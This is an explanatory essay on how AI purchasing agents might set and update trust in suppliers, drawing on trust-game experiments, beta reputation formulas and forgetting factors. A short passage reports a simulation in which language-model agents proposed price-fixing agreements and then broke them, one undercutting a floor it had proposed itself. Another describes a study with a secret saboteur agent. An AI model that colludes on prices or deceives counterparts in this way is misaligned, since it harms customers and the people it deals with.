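# Should AI agents base their trust in counterparts on past interactions?

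## Trust games, repeated games and the two ways trust goes wrong

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that writes messages, places orders and spends money on someone's behalf. Suppose a manufacturer uses one to buy parts from a supplier that uses its own agent to sell them. The purchasing agent has paid in advance for eight orders and received all eight. The ninth does not arrive. The supplier's agent blames a broken-down lorry and asks for payment in advance on the tenth. The purchasing agent can pay as before, ask for safer terms or go elsewhere, and the record of eight deliveries and one failure is nearly all the evidence it has.

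For decades, economists have used simple games played for real money to study how much weight people give a counterpart's record. The same question now applies to software agents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. According to Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, Walmart and the shipping company Maersk use agents to deal with their many small suppliers, and a single bot can run 2,000 negotiations at the same time. Staff can hardly read every exchange at that scale, so a poor rule for handling a late delivery does damage in many negotiations.

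The agent's counterpart is the program or person it deals with. Trust means risking a loss in the expectation that the counterpart will cooperate. The agent shows trust by what it stakes or leaves unchecked, so paying in advance counts as trust but sending a friendly message does not. A defection is any failure to cooperate, whatever its cause, so the missing ninth delivery is a defection even if the lorry really did break down.

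### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, devised what became the standard laboratory measure of trust. They paired students anonymously and gave each $10. The first mover could send any part of the $10 to the second. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second mover then decided how much to send back, if anything. Each pair played once, with no contract, no reputation to protect and no means of punishment. A purely selfish second mover keeps everything, and a first mover who foresees this sends nothing.

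The students did not behave like that. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 first movers sent something. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five people sent the whole $10. Of the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than $1, twelve returned nothing or a single dollar, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. On average, sending money left the first movers about 50 cents worse off.

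Berg and colleagues also ran a version in which a new group first read a report of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. First movers sent hardly more than before, $5.36 on average, but they got $6.46 back, a gain of $1.10. The improvement in paybacks was significant only at the 10 percent level. The report described other students from the same university, not the person on the other side, so it was closer to an industry average than to the purchasing agent's file on its supplier.

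Later experiments look broadly similar. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, first movers sent 50 percent of their money and second movers returned 37 percent of the amount available, according to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024). Kovacs and colleagues also ran the game with 7,236 people, in samples representative of the adult population of six rich countries. Their participants sent 60 percent and returned 34 percent of the amount available, which included the second mover's own 10 units.

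When the sum triples, the sender breaks even if a third of the tripled amount comes back, so a return of 37 percent leaves a small profit. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a survey by the economist Colin Camerer that puts the average return to trust at around zero. That average is not much use to an agent, because it combines people who return almost nothing with people who return more than they were due. Whoever can tell the two apart will do far better than someone who treats every stranger as typical. People do try to tell them apart when they meet the same partner repeatedly. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with over 8,000 participants, found that the partner's rate of reciprocation was by far the strongest influence on how trust changed.

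The amount sent is an imperfect measure of trust, because some people simply like to give. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews an experiment by James Cox that separates trust from generosity. First movers sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and still sent $3.63 when the other player had no way to return anything. Betrayal aversion, a dislike of losing to a cheat over and above losing to chance, may have the opposite effect and make the amount sent understate trust. The measurement problem is more severe with language models. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 sent $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 when no return was possible. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the problem remains, because a model can send money for reasons that have little to do with what it expects back.

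### A version with round numbers

In a simpler game, the agent has 10 units and can either keep them or send them to the counterpart. If the agent sends them, they triple to 30, and the counterpart returns either 15 or nothing. In the purchasing case, sending the units is like paying in advance, and getting 15 back is like receiving a delivery worth more to the buyer than it cost.

Allowing only "all" or "nothing" loses less than one might think. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, considered a trustee that returns a share α of the multiplied sum with probability p, and otherwise returns nothing. If K is the multiplier and the agent sends a fraction r of its money, its expected gain, as a share of that money, is

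(αpK − 1) × r.

With α and p fixed, this is a straight line in r, so the agent should send everything if the bracket is positive and nothing if it is negative. Nobandegani and colleagues checked this with a learning program over 20,000 trials. In one setting, with the payoffs of the round-number game and a trustee that paid back half the time (α = 0.5, K = 3, p = 0.5), the bracket is −0.25, and the program learned to send nothing.

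Their proof also covers trustees that behave better as the sum grows, but not a counterpart that is honest with small sums and cheats on large ones. With that counterpart, the best amount to entrust can be an intermediate one, and a good record on small orders is rather weak evidence of how it will handle a big one.

### Why future rounds can sustain cooperation

In the trust game, only the first mover takes a risk. Often both sides take one at once, and the usual model for that is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

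In a 2026 simulation by the company Andon Labs, three language models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. All of them bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. Vending Times reports that Sol broke two agreements, Kimi K3 one and Claude Opus 5 eleven. These counts are not a simple ranking of bad behaviour, because some of the agreements were price-fixing deals whose failure would have benefited customers.

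*Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* gives the orthodox view that a self-interested player has no reason to trust unless there is a prospect of repeated play. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that both players cooperate until one defects, then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3 per round for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now gets 5 immediately and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

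The game with 10 units gives the same result. A counterpart that keeps all 30 gains 15 more in that round than one that returns half. If the agent then never sends again, the counterpart loses the 15 it would have kept in each later round. Returning half every round is worth 15/(1 − δ) to the counterpart and keeping everything is worth 30, so the two are equal at δ = 1/2.

So a record of past dealings gives an agent evidence about a counterpart, and the agent's habit of acting on that record gives the counterpart a reason to behave well. An agent could judge every supplier accurately and still encourage them to cheat if they learned that it pays in advance whatever their record.

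This argument has weaknesses. If both players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in it because there is no future cooperation to lose. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. A supplier's agent that can return under a new name also has little to lose by defecting, however many orders the buyer has planned. The calculation also assumes that nobody defects by accident. Under the rule of defecting for good after one failure, a single broken-down lorry would end a relationship that both companies wanted to keep.

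### Calibration and the two errors

An agent's trust estimate is the probability it currently assigns to the counterpart cooperating next time. Trust is calibrated when it matches the counterpart's actual trustworthiness. If the agent's estimate for a group of suppliers is 90 percent, about nine in ten of their deliveries should arrive. The agent's conduct should also match, so that it risks a lot with counterparts that will honour its trust and little with those that won't.

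One failure does not prove an estimate wrong. If a supplier delivers nine times in ten and its failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one failure in nine orders is about 61 percent. An estimate also has to match the reliability of the particular counterpart, not just the average across counterparts. A buyer that puts every supplier at 85 percent may have the market average right but still be wrong about each firm.

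A counterparty's willingness to trust others may be a poor guide to whether it is trustworthy itself. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a study in which 100 people played both roles of the trust game. Those who sent at least half their money returned 16 percent on average in the other role, while those who sent less returned 18 percent, a difference that was not significant. This suggests that a supplier that readily extends credit to others is no safer to pay in advance.

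Trust can miss its mark in two directions. The agent may trust a counterpart that deliberately takes advantage of it, which is exploitation. Or it may refuse a counterpart that would have cooperated, which is missed cooperation. The payoffs in the 10-unit game are these:

| | Counterpart would return 15 | Counterpart would return nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends 10 | Agent 15, counterpart 15 | Agent 0, counterpart 30 |
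| Agent keeps 10 | Agent 10, counterpart 0 | Agent 10, counterpart 0 |

The agent loses 10 units if it is exploited and 5 if it misses a chance to cooperate. These two amounts determine the trust threshold, the lowest probability of cooperation at which sending has a higher expected payoff than keeping. Exploitation is the worse error in a single round, but over many rounds this can easily reverse. A cheated agent can stop after losing 10, whereas an agent that wrongly refuses a good supplier loses 5 on every order and has lost more by the third. Missed cooperation also reduces the total, because 20 of the 30 units are never created, whereas exploitation gives all 30 to the counterpart.

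When a counterparty exploits an agent's trust, anyone who reads the agent's log can find evidence of it, such as a premature payment. Vending-Bench 2, an earlier Andon Labs test, has an agent run a simulated business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers and delayed or failed deliveries among the hazards. Futurism reports that Andon Labs linked the weak performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to "having too much trust in its environment and its suppliers", and that in one case the model paid a supplier before it had an order specification.

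Missed cooperation is much harder to find, because the two cells in the bottom row of the table are identical. According to Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, one defining feature of a trust situation is that the second player can honour or abuse trust only if the first player shows some. When the agent keeps its 10 units, the log records only "kept 10", whether the agent avoided a cheat or turned away an honest partner. Better bookkeeping does not help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its shopkeeping agent a customer-relationship system, software that sales departments use to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Even if such a system holds every late delivery, it cannot include the deliveries that a rejected supplier would have made.

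The people an agent works for may not notice either. In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude agents trade real belongings for 69 of its employees, with no human involvement once the bargaining began. *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic had not made the market especially adversarial, so the experiment offers little evidence about cheating, but it does offer some about unnoticed losses. Anthropic ran four copies of the market and gave some people a weaker model in two of them. The same broken bicycle, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The losses came from worse bargains, not refused ones, and people overlooked them even though the survey showed them their results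 from all four markets. Of the 28 who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 ranked the weaker model's results higher. A manufacturer with one purchasing agent has no parallel markets, so it would have to create a comparison, for instance by having the agent occasionally place a small order with a supplier it had stopped using.

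## Setting a starting level of trust and updating it from the record

Before each order, the purchasing agent has to compare how likely the supplier is to deliver with how likely delivery would have to be for paying in advance to make sense. The second probability depends only on the payoffs, so the agent can work it out before it knows anything about the supplier.

### The trust threshold

Let S be the safe payoff, which the agent gets if it doesn't trust. Let G be what it gets if it trusts and the counterpart cooperates, and B what it gets if it trusts and the counterpart defects. If the counterpart cooperates with probability p, trusting brings in pG + (1 − p)B on average. That is more than S when

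p > (S − B)/(G − B).

In the 10-unit game, S is 10, G is 15 and B is 0, so the threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. An agent that puts the chance of cooperation at 0.6 should keep its money, even though it thinks cooperation is more likely than not.

The threshold depends on how the possible loss compares with the possible gain. Here the agent risks 10 to gain 5, so it needs odds of two to one. If it risked 10 to gain 1, the threshold would be 10/11, or 0.91. Better terms can lower the threshold. If the buyer in the first trade could recover 4 of its 10 units after a failed delivery, B would be 4 and the threshold would fall to 6/11, or 0.55. An agent that doubts a supplier may therefore do better to bargain over deposits and refunds than to look for more evidence.

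The formula treats a loss of 10 units as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 1, so a small firm that one bad order could bankrupt should require a higher probability than the formula gives. It also ignores everything after the current round, which matters a great deal with strangers.

### Turning a record into an estimate

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to get a trust estimate from a record. They had online marketplaces in mind, where strangers trade and a lawsuit often costs more than the goods. The agent keeps two counts for each counterpart, r for good outcomes and s for bad ones, and its estimate is

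(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

Eight deliveries and no failures give 9/10, or 0.90. The missing ninth delivery lowers this to 9/11, or 0.82. That is still well above 0.67, so an agent using this rule would pay in advance for the tenth order.

The extra 1 and 2 come from a short argument in probability. The supplier has some unknown reliability p. Before any dealings, the agent regards every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each delivery multiplies the plausibility of a given p by p, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − p. After r deliveries and s failures, the plausibility of p is proportional to

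p^r × (1 − p)^s.

This curve is a beta distribution, written Beta(r + 1, s + 1), and its mean is the formula above. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad give Beta(8, 2) and an estimate of 0.8. The counts don't have to be whole numbers. For example, a delivery that arrives complete but late could add 0.5 to both r and s.

The width of the curve shows how uncertain the estimate is. For Beta(α, β) the variance is αβ/[(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]. A supplier with 8 successful deliveries and no failures has an estimate of 0.90, and so does one with 89 successful deliveries and 9 failures, but the standard deviation is 0.09 for the first and 0.03 for the second. An agent that cares only about its average payoff in the next round can ignore this difference, because that payoff depends only on the mean. The difference matters when the agent updates its estimates, because one more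 failure lowers the first supplier's to 0.82 and the second's only to 0.89.

Some designers want the agent to act directly on the uncertainty. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that, for high-stakes decisions, uses the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval as the trust score, which is n/(n + 3.84) after n successes and no failures. Under this rule, the agent in the 10-unit game would pay in advance only after eight successful deliveries, and the missing ninth would lower the score to 0.56 and end the arrangement. Most cheats would not get far with such an agent, but neither would most honest suppliers unless the agent had some other way of getting through the first eight orders.

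### Where to start with a stranger

The ordinary beta estimate has a milder form of the same problem. With no record, r and s are both 0 and the estimate is 0.5, which is below 0.67, so an agent that considers only the current round keeps its money. It therefore learns nothing, its estimate stays at 0.5, and it never orders, even from a perfectly honest supplier. A first order would cost it only 2.5 units on average (an expected 7.5 instead of 10), and an agent that looked further ahead might well pay that for the information.

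One remedy is to start from the base rate, the share of similar counterparts that cooperate. Choosing which counterparts count as similar matters more than the calculation. In the original trust game, only 43 percent of the second movers who received a meaningful sum paid back more than their partner had sent, so an agent that took its base rate from those anonymous students would still refuse to start dealing with a new counterpart. Suppliers that have a company name and hope for further orders are a different population, and the buyer's own files are the obvious source for their base rate.

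Suppose those files show that suppliers deliver 85 percent of the time. The agent can enter this as a number of imaginary past orders, for instance 17 deliveries and 3 failures, which means starting from Beta(17, 3) instead of Beta(1, 1). It could also start from Beta(1.7, 0.3), which has the same mean. If a new supplier never delivers anything, an agent that started from Beta(1.7, 0.3) stops after one lost payment, at an estimate of 0.57, while one that started from Beta(17, 3) makes six payments before it stops. Beta(17, 3) is right only if suppliers' reliabilities typically lie within about 8 percentage points of the average. For Beta(1.7, 0.3), the corresponding figure is 21 points. The designer therefore needs to look up how much suppliers vary as well as their average reliability.

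A language model has its own starting expectations, even if nobody has set them. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured these in 20 models. They showed a model five past trust-game transactions and asked what share of the money the next second mover would return. They then generated five new transactions from its answer and repeated the process 30 times. Because little information passes from one step to the next, the influence of the first five transactions fades and the model's own expectation remains. GPT-4.1's expectation came closest to what human players return, while Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 expected less. Newer models have since replaced these, but a company that upgrades its agent could change its starting trust in every new supplier without noticing.

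GPT-4.1's average forecast of what the sender would get back also changed with the wording, ranging from 30 to 45 percent as Yan and colleagues varied their description of the sender. Describing the sender as warm added 16 points, and describing the sender as competent but not warm added 2. It seems safer to give the agent an explicit number for its starting level of trust than to let the wording of a prompt determine it.

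Third-party reputation is a second remedy. In the beta system, the agent adds other buyers' counts to its own, counting each report only once. But these reports can be unreliable. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites research showing that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that users returned praise and retaliated against criticism. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales beforehand, a trick that false identities make easier.

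Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reputation of the referee who gives it. Suppose a referee reports 20 deliveries by a supplier and no failures. If the agent has found this referee's advice right eight times and never wrong, their formula counts the 20 deliveries as 5.3, and the estimate for the supplier is 0.86. If the agent has checked the referee only once, the 20 deliveries count as 0.87 and the estimate is 0.65, just short of the threshold. If the agent has never checked the referee, the report counts as zero and the estimate stays at 0.5. This is sensible, but it makes reputation least helpful in a new market, where the agent doesn't know the referees either.

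A third approach is to make the first order small. This doesn't lower the threshold. If the agent sends 1 of its 10 units, it risks 1 to gain 0.5, so the threshold is still 0.67 and the short-sighted agent still refuses. But a small order does reduce the expected loss from testing the counterparty, from 2.5 units to 0.25. It therefore helps an agent that already places some value on learning, though what the agent learns may not carry over to large orders.

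The base rate from the purchasing agent's own files looks like the best starting point, because no outsider has had a chance to inflate it. The agent can then raise or lower the figure for a particular firm based on the firm's references, giving them less than full weight. A small first order limits the damage if the figure is wrong.

### OpenAI's guidance on counterparties

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, touches on unfamiliar counterparts in a passage about side effects. When a model uses a tool, it should evaluate the trustworthiness of the tool and of "any specific endpoint or counterparty involved". Even a reputable tool can be risky if the destination seems unreliable or asks for information it doesn't need. In one example, a user asks about a tax credit, and a web page offers instant verification to anyone who puts their social security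 number into a link. The model should keep looking for a more legitimate source.

By default, text that reaches the model through tools has no authority over it. If the supplier's agent demands payment in advance, the model should consider the demand but has no duty to obey it. The model must also stay within limits agreed with the user, such as a maximum cost, and should prefer reversible actions.

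This advice is reasonable but deals mainly with the payoffs. A spending limit caps the stake, and a reversible payment raises B and so lowers the threshold. The passage gives no starting probability for a stranger and no rule for changing it after a good or bad experience, so whoever builds the purchasing agent has to supply both. The document does tell models to assume good intentions, but that instruction concerns users.

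### Forgetting old evidence

A plain count gives a delivery from three years ago the same weight as last week's. Jøsang and Ismail therefore include a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Each time a new outcome arrives, the agent multiplies both old counts by λ and then adds the new outcome. With λ = 1 all outcomes have equal weight, and with λ = 0 only the latest has any.

With λ = 0.8, eight deliveries add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4.16, and the estimate is 5.16/6.16, or 0.84. When the ninth delivery doesn't arrive, the good count falls to 3.33 and the bad count rises by 1, which lowers the estimate to 0.68. A second failure would lower it to 0.57, and the agent would stop paying in advance. Under the plain count, successive failures give 0.82, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64, so the agent would keep paying in advance after three failures in a row and stop after the fourth.

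Suppose first that the supplier has changed for good, perhaps because a dishonest owner has taken over, and will never deliver again. The agent loses 10 units on each order until its estimate falls below 0.67:

| Forgetting factor | Estimate after 8 deliveries | After one failure | Loss before trust ends | Loss if 80 deliveries came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 40 (4 failures) | 400 (40 failures) |
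| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 20 (2 failures) | 40 (4 failures) |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 20 (2 failures) | 20 (2 failures) |

The last column shows why a plain count is dangerous in a long relationship. At this threshold, the agent tolerates a run of failures about half as long as the run of deliveries before it, so a better past record lets the supplier's new owner take more from the agent.

Now suppose the supplier is still reliable but misses one delivery because a lorry breaks down. All three agents keep ordering because their estimates stay above 0.67, so none of the settings costs anything extra. If the same lorry also holds up the tenth order, the agent with the plain count keeps ordering, with an estimate of 0.75, but the two forgetting agents stop and lose 5 units on each order they refuse. In the changed-supplier case, stopping after two failures instead of four saved 20 units, so four refused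 orders cancel that saving. If the firm expects to need 20 more orders, stopping at the second failure pays only if the agent is more than 83 percent sure that the supplier has changed.

That calculation assumes that an agent never returns to a supplier it has stopped using. This is true in this game, at least without a probe, because the estimate moves towards 0.5 as both counts fade, and 0.5 is still below the threshold. If the agent had started from a base rate of 85 percent, its estimate would move towards 0.85 instead, and it would eventually try the supplier again.

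Factors of 0.9 and 0.8 differ in how they treat an honest supplier that occasionally fails, although they look similar in the table on a short record. After the missing ninth delivery, the agent needs five deliveries in a row before it can tolerate another failure if λ = 0.8, but only one if λ = 0.9. A supplier that delivers nine times in ten, with independent failures, has a 41 percent chance of failing again within those five orders and a 10 percent chance of failing on the next one. The purchasing agent should therefore use 0.9 at this stage.

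Forgetting also limits how high trust can go. With λ = 0.8, the total evidence never exceeds 5, so the estimate cannot exceed 6/7, or about 0.86. In the thin-margin trade, where the threshold is 0.91, this agent would never trust anyone. With λ = 0.9, it would need 22 consecutive deliveries to trust a counterpart, compared with ten under a plain count. A designer who picks a forgetting factor without checking it against the threshold can accidentally rule out a class of trades.

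Several recent designs discount past dealings by how much time has passed instead of by how many dealings have followed. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a shared reputation service for web agents in which ratings lose half their weight every three days. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses a half-life of 30 days. In both systems, an inactive agent's score moves back towards 0.5. For a supplier with eight fresh deliveries and no failures, the score would drop to 0.67 after nine days in Cairn and about 48 days in the other system. Such short half-lives may suit web agents, because operators can alter them overnight. But if a manufacturer orders a part only once a quarter, each supplier's score would be back near 0.5 by the next order.

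*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a common knowledge base, uses a form of decay that would suit the manufacturer better. It shrinks both parameters of the beta distribution in the same proportion, so the estimate stays the same and only confidence in it declines. A supplier at Beta(9, 1) that has been inactive long enough to reach Beta(2.25, 0.25) still has an estimate of 0.90 and gets its next order. If it fails on that order, the estimate drops to 0.64 and the agent stops ordering.

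### From an accurate estimate to a decision

Language-model agents can keep such estimates fairly well. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 successive deals over a project, each covering five issues. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents reported good and bad conduct by the others, such as a confirmed compromise or an unexplained reversal. A program then updated the beta estimates with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Each negotiation added at most one unit of evidence, however many incidents an agent reported.

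In the main setting, honest agents using the beta method gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 90 to 95 percent of assessments. Letting the model judge trust by its own criteria worked better for Gemini-2.5-Flash (98 percent) and worse for Grok-4.1-Fast (75 to 89 percent). The beta method was never the best for either model, but it was the only one that stayed above 89 percent in every condition. The saboteur's score hardly moved, ending between 0.42 and 0.51, while trust in the honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.67 would have correctly separated the honest parties from the saboteur.

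When agents received trust scores without advice on how to use them, they did not reach significantly more deals than agents with no scores. Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok-4.1-Fast the same scores with explicit instructions for using them in proposals and votes. The instructions raised its agreement rate by 17 to 31 percentage points in the setting with only one hard bargainer. Gemini had the most accurate scores but gained less, and it often disregarded them when its vote was decisive. When the researchers kept the instructions but made the scores uninformative by fixing them all at 0.5, agreement fell below the no-trust level in three of four cases.

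*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports a related weakness in models, which made poor use of their history with other agents and relied on superficial cues in the current exchange. Both findings favour using ordinary code to keep the purchasing agent's counts and compare its estimate with the threshold. The language model can judge whether a delivery was satisfactory, since that requires reading and interpretation.

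### What the count leaves out

The beta estimate treats all past outcomes as equally informative about the next one. If a supplier fills eight orders worth 1 unit each and then keeps the money for an order worth 10, the plain count still gives 0.82. Jøsang and Ismail allow for this by weighting each transaction by its value. If the large order counts as 1 and each small one as 0.1, the estimate is 1.8/3.8, or 0.47, and the agent stops ordering from the supplier.

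Weighting by value helps, but it still yields a single probability for orders of every size. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their model and suggest a hierarchical or conditional one if trustworthiness varies with the amount sent. The agent would then keep a separate estimate for each range of order values and adjust each one slightly using data from the other ranges.

The type of task raises a similar problem. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives an agent with an excellent record in coding a starting trust score of 0.5 the first time it acts in medicine. This prevents a reputation in one field from overriding a specialist in another. Applied to the supplier, the rule would mean refusing to prepay for brackets after eight good deliveries of bolts, which seems too strict.

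*How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) divides trustworthiness for a task into whether someone can do it and whether they will. This distinction supports a middle course, because skill at making bolts is weak evidence of skill at making brackets, but a habit of honouring prepaid orders probably carries over. If the agent counts each bolt delivery as a quarter of a bracket delivery, eight of them give an estimate of 0.75, which is enough to place the order.

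Centeio Jorge and colleagues also had 54 people collect products in a simulated supermarket alongside simple artificial agents. Signs of ability, benevolence and integrity had some influence on how trustworthy the participants were, but their playing strategy and what they thought they stood to gain or lose mattered more. This counts against any method that treats reliability as a fixed trait. The beta model does so by assigning each party a single probability of success that never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). A forgetting factor lets the estimate follow changes in reliability, but the agent's own behaviour may have caused those changes.

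Suppose a counterpart in the repeated prisoner's dilemma copies whatever the agent did in the previous round. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, a software fault makes the agent defect four times in a row. The counterpart responds with four defections, and the agent's estimate of it falls from 0.90 to 0.64. The counts omit the agent's own moves, so they don't show that the counterpart never defected first.

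A counterpart that works out the threshold can also exploit the rule. In the 10-unit game, it could cooperate just over two times in three and keep everything the rest of the time. Under a plain count, the agent's estimate would stay slightly above 0.67, so the agent would keep sending. The agent would earn barely more than 10 units a round, about what it would have if it never trusted anyone, while the counterpart would make nearly 20 instead of the 15 it would get by always cooperating.

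## Judging what a defection shows

The beta count adds 1 to the bad outcomes whether the supplier kept the money or its lorry broke down. The buyer loses 10 units either way, but the cause affects what it should expect from the tenth order. One breakdown is hardly a reason to expect another, whereas a supplier that kept one payment will probably keep the next. People also care about the cause for its own sake, and several experiments have measured how much.

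### Losing to a person and losing to chance

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether people treat trusting a stranger as an ordinary gamble. First movers could take a safe $10 or trust a second mover. If they trusted, both players got $15 when the second mover was honest, but the first mover got $8 and the second mover $22 when the second mover cheated. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each first mover for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would trust. The first mover then trusted if the share of honest second movers in the session reached that figure, and otherwise got the safe $10. First movers couldn't influence the share by misstating their figure, so they had no reason to lie.

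The average answer in the trust game was 0.54. It fell to 0.32 in a second version, where a draw of marbles determined the outcome but a passive second person still received the other payoff. With no second person, it was 0.37. The payoffs were the same in all three, and the formula for the trust threshold gives (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or 0.29. People therefore wanted much better odds when another person decided the outcome than when marbles did, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute to betrayal aversion. If the other amounts count at face value, an answer of 0.54 means that being cheated and left with $8 felt like getting $4.13.

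Each group had only 25 to 31 first movers. Bohnet and Zeckhauser also concede that a dislike of giving up control, or of having to judge a stranger, could produce the same gap.

*Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) found the opposite. First movers could keep $5 or pass it to a second mover. If they passed it, it grew to $20, and the second mover returned either $10 or nothing. The researchers told some first movers that 46 percent of second movers were honest and told others that 80 percent were. Each first mover also decided whether to enter a lottery with the same odds and prizes. At 46 percent, 54.3 percent trusted but only 28.6 percent gambled, even though trusting returned an average of $4.60, less than the $5 they already had. At 80 percent, 70 percent trusted and 77.5 percent gambled, not a significant difference.

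Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people dislike showing a particular person that they distrust them. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants didn't have to do this, because they stated their conditions for trusting in general terms. A refusal also left the partner with nothing in one experiment and $10 in the other, although Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite later data in which this made no difference.

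More recent studies disagree about whether betrayal aversion affects trust. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a brain-imaging experiment in which people trusted a computer that chose at random in 63 percent of rounds and a human in 49 percent. But Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions*, ran two laboratory studies with 839 participants and found no sign that betrayal aversion guided their decisions. So a designer who wanted an agent to react to betrayal as people do wouldn't know which way to adjust it.

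### Whether an agent should mind being betrayed

An agent that spends a company's money has little reason to add a penalty for betrayal to its trust threshold. If it treated a loss to a cheat as 2.9 times its actual size, the ratio implied by Bohnet and Zeckhauser's average, its threshold in the 10-unit game would rise from 0.67 to 0.85. The purchasing agent's estimate after the missing ninth delivery is 0.82, so it would stop paying in advance after a single failure in nine orders.

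The best argument for betrayal aversion is that it deters cheats. In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, Aimone and Houser (2011) used a game in which an investor could split $10 evenly with a partner or let the partner decide, which tripled the money. The partner then chose between an even split of $15 each and keeping $28, leaving the investor $2. When partners had no reason to doubt that the investor would learn their choice, 66.3 percent of them cheated. In another treatment, investors were paid based on a random draw from all the partners' choices, so they never learned what their own partner had done. Everyone knew this in advance, and 85.3 percent of partners cheated.

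Trusting returned $6.38 on average in the first case and $3.91 in the second, compared with a safe $5. Aimone and Houser conclude that people who mind being betrayed get better treatment when their partners know it. Part of the difference may have another cause, since in the second treatment both groups were also in one room and heard each other's instructions read aloud.

It is doubtful whether this protection extends to software. Aimone and Houser think partners held back because they didn't want to hurt the investor, and a supplier may not worry about hurting a purchasing program. The agent can still warn suppliers that it records every missed delivery and investigates the cause, which requires no change to its threshold. In repeated dealings, the risk of losing future orders also gives suppliers a reason to behave.

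### How people recover from a breach

Even an agent with no aversion to betrayal should treat deliberate cheating as a worse sign than an accident. People seem to do this when a lie accompanies the failure. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people play seven rounds of a trust game in which they could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, tripling it to $18. The partner followed a script, returning nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Half the participants also received handwritten notes before the first two rounds, falsely promising to return $12. Before round 3, participants received a promise to return $9 from then on, an apology, both or neither.

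Among people who received no message before round 3, those who had read the false notes were 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money in round 6, after three honest returns in a row. Schweitzer and colleagues' fitted model put the long-run gap at 37 points. Trust largely recovered in the group that had suffered the same losses without being lied to.

A promise raised the share of people passing in round 3 by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied before making it. By round 6 the difference was only 7 points, because more of the people who had received no promise were passing after seeing the partner's conduct improve. If the partner had sent false notes earlier, a new promise had almost no effect in round 3. The apology had no significant effect on recovery, whether or not the partner had lied. It admitted fault and expressed regret but gave no reason for the behaviour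 and offered no money back.

The lies were profitable at first because they persuaded more people to pass in the opening rounds. By lying, the scripted partner would have earned roughly $4 a round more in rounds 1 and 2 but about $2 a round less in the next four, so nearly all the gain would have gone by round 6. Because more of the deceived participants passed early on, more of them also lost money, and some of their later distrust may be due to the loss rather than the lie.

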